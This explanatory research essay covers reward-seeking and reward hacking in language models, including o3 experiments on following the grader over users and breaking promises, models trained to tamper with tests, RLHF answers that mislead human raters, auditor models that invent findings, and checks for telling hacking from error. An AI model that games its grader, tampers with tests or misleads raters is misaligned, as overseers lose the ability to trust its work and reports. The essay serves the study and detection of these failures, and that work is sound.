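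The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while in the other's these preferences were reversed. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

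The opposition between grader and users matters. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that copied the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. With opposed preferences, the two motives lead to different code. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = log-odds of the style when the grader rewards it − log-odds of the style when users prefer it

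A positive gap means the grader's preference had more influence than the users'. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Its base model had also favored the grader before this training.

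They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They averaged the results over three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so later versions had not just become better at absorbing documents in general. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

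Another experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
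|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before reading any documents, so the documents mainly affected it when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest, which would affect the individual percentages more than the gap between them.

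Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Since the documents never mentioned tampering with tests, the two models had apparently learned something broader than test tampering.

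All the evidence for an increase in reward-seeking during ordinary training comes from the one o3 run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning many times before the method worked reliably. The two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

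Reward-seeking would change how a policy learns to exploit grader errors. An ordinary policy must happen to produce a wrong answer that passes the grader before training can reinforce it, so it may never learn rare exploits. A policy that infers what its grader checks can find such answers deliberately, even on tasks it has never seen. Correcting the grader would still help, as the drop from 87% to 9% suggests, but the improvement might last only while the policy expects that grader to be used.

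### When reward-seeking spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough.

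The growth equation from *Beam Model Technical Report* helps explain why. Suppose training covers n kinds of task. A particular trick works on only one kind, while reasoning about what the grader checks earns the same reward on all of them. Training then reinforces the trick in only one batch out of n. As long as both strategies are rare, the time each needs to spread is inversely proportional to its starting share and to how often training reinforces it. Reasoning about the grader therefore spreads first if n is larger than the ratio of the two starting shares. If it is 100 times rarer than the trick at the start, it spreads first once training covers more than about 100 kinds of task.

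This is awkward for developers because adding more varied tasks is also the usual way to stop a policy from relying on a narrow shortcut. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety may not remove reward-seeking, since a policy that correctly predicts its grader gets as much reward as one that does what the developers intended. But their o3 experiment did not vary the mix of tasks, so it does not test the prediction about variety.

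### Responses that persuade without being correct

Policies can exploit human raters as well as automated checks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the answers convinced people more often but were no more likely to be right. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. As in the test-suite example, this rate changed because the answers had changed.

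Raters can agree more often when training teaches the policy to write wrong answers whose mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose each rater independently spots the mistake in a wrong answer 80% of the time. Two raters then reach the same verdict on 68% of wrong answers. If training lowers each rater's detection rate to 5%, the two agree on more than 90% of wrong answers, because both usually miss the mistake. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would wrongly think the labels had improved.

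AI judges have the same weakness. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models and report hidden misbehavior, which they had planted in some of them. They first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or for whether it had identified the planted behavior. The auditing model learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established.

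Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that proved harder to exploit. They also had to mix in some harmless targets to keep false accusations rare. In their best setup, which devoted half of each batch to this calibration, the score for avoiding false accusations stayed above 99% while the quality of the audits rose above that of a much larger model. Because the researchers had planted the misbehavior themselves, they could check the reports against the truth throughout training. Developers don't have a known correct answer to check against for most of the requests that human raters judge.

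### Telling hacking from other errors

The most direct test is to have experts grade a fresh sample of the trained policy's responses, especially those that the grader accepted. In the test-suite example, 11% of accepted programs are wrong by the end of training, up from 3% before training. A random sample of 200 accepted programs would estimate the 11% figure to within about four percentage points. The experts need enough time and the right tools, since a policy that has learned to persuade hurried raters may persuade hurried experts too. At least two experts should grade each response independently so that the developer can check whether they agree.

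Developers can also score the policy with a held-out grader, which isn't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the training grader. This matches the rise and fall of gold reward in simulations. The check can miss errors that both graders share, such as a common preference for confident answers. If developers penalize the policy for what the held-out grader catches, that grader becomes part of training and loses its value. When a monitor finds an exploit, METR recommends repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

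Error rates are most useful when developers track them throughout training, but a rising false positive rate does not prove that hacking has spread. Suppose half of all programs are wrong at first, and 1% of the wrong ones use special-casing, which is 0.5% of the total. If training cuts wrong programs to 10% of the total and special-casing programs stay at 0.5%, the special-casing ones are now 5% of the wrong programs. The false positive rate rises from 3% to 7%, even though the policy special-cases no more often than before. The share of all programs that are both wrong and accepted falls from 1.5% to 0.7%. With widespread hacking, as in the earlier example, that share would have risen to about 10%.

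| Check | Random grader error | Reward hacking | Disagreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade accepted responses late in training | They agree on scattered mistakes | They agree on mistakes with a common pattern | They stay divided when asked again |
| Held-out grader scores the policy at each stage | No growing gap | Training score pulls ahead | Result depends on whose preferences the held-out grader learned |
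| Wrong but accepted responses, as a share of all responses | Falls as the policy improves | Rises | Depends on whose standard counts |

A model's written reasoning provides further but incomplete evidence of reward hacking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The models therefore took at least some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

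People can also disagree about what counts as hacking. On one task in METR's tests, models often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as hacking but acknowledged that it may not be cheating when there is nothing to find. On another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR left the task out of its count because it could not tell whether they had broken the rule deliberately or lost track of it. Intent matters for judging how a model will behave elsewhere, but to measure residual error, a developer needs to know only whether the grader accepted a response that fails the intended standard. On tasks like these, a clearer rule would settle more cases than a better detector would.
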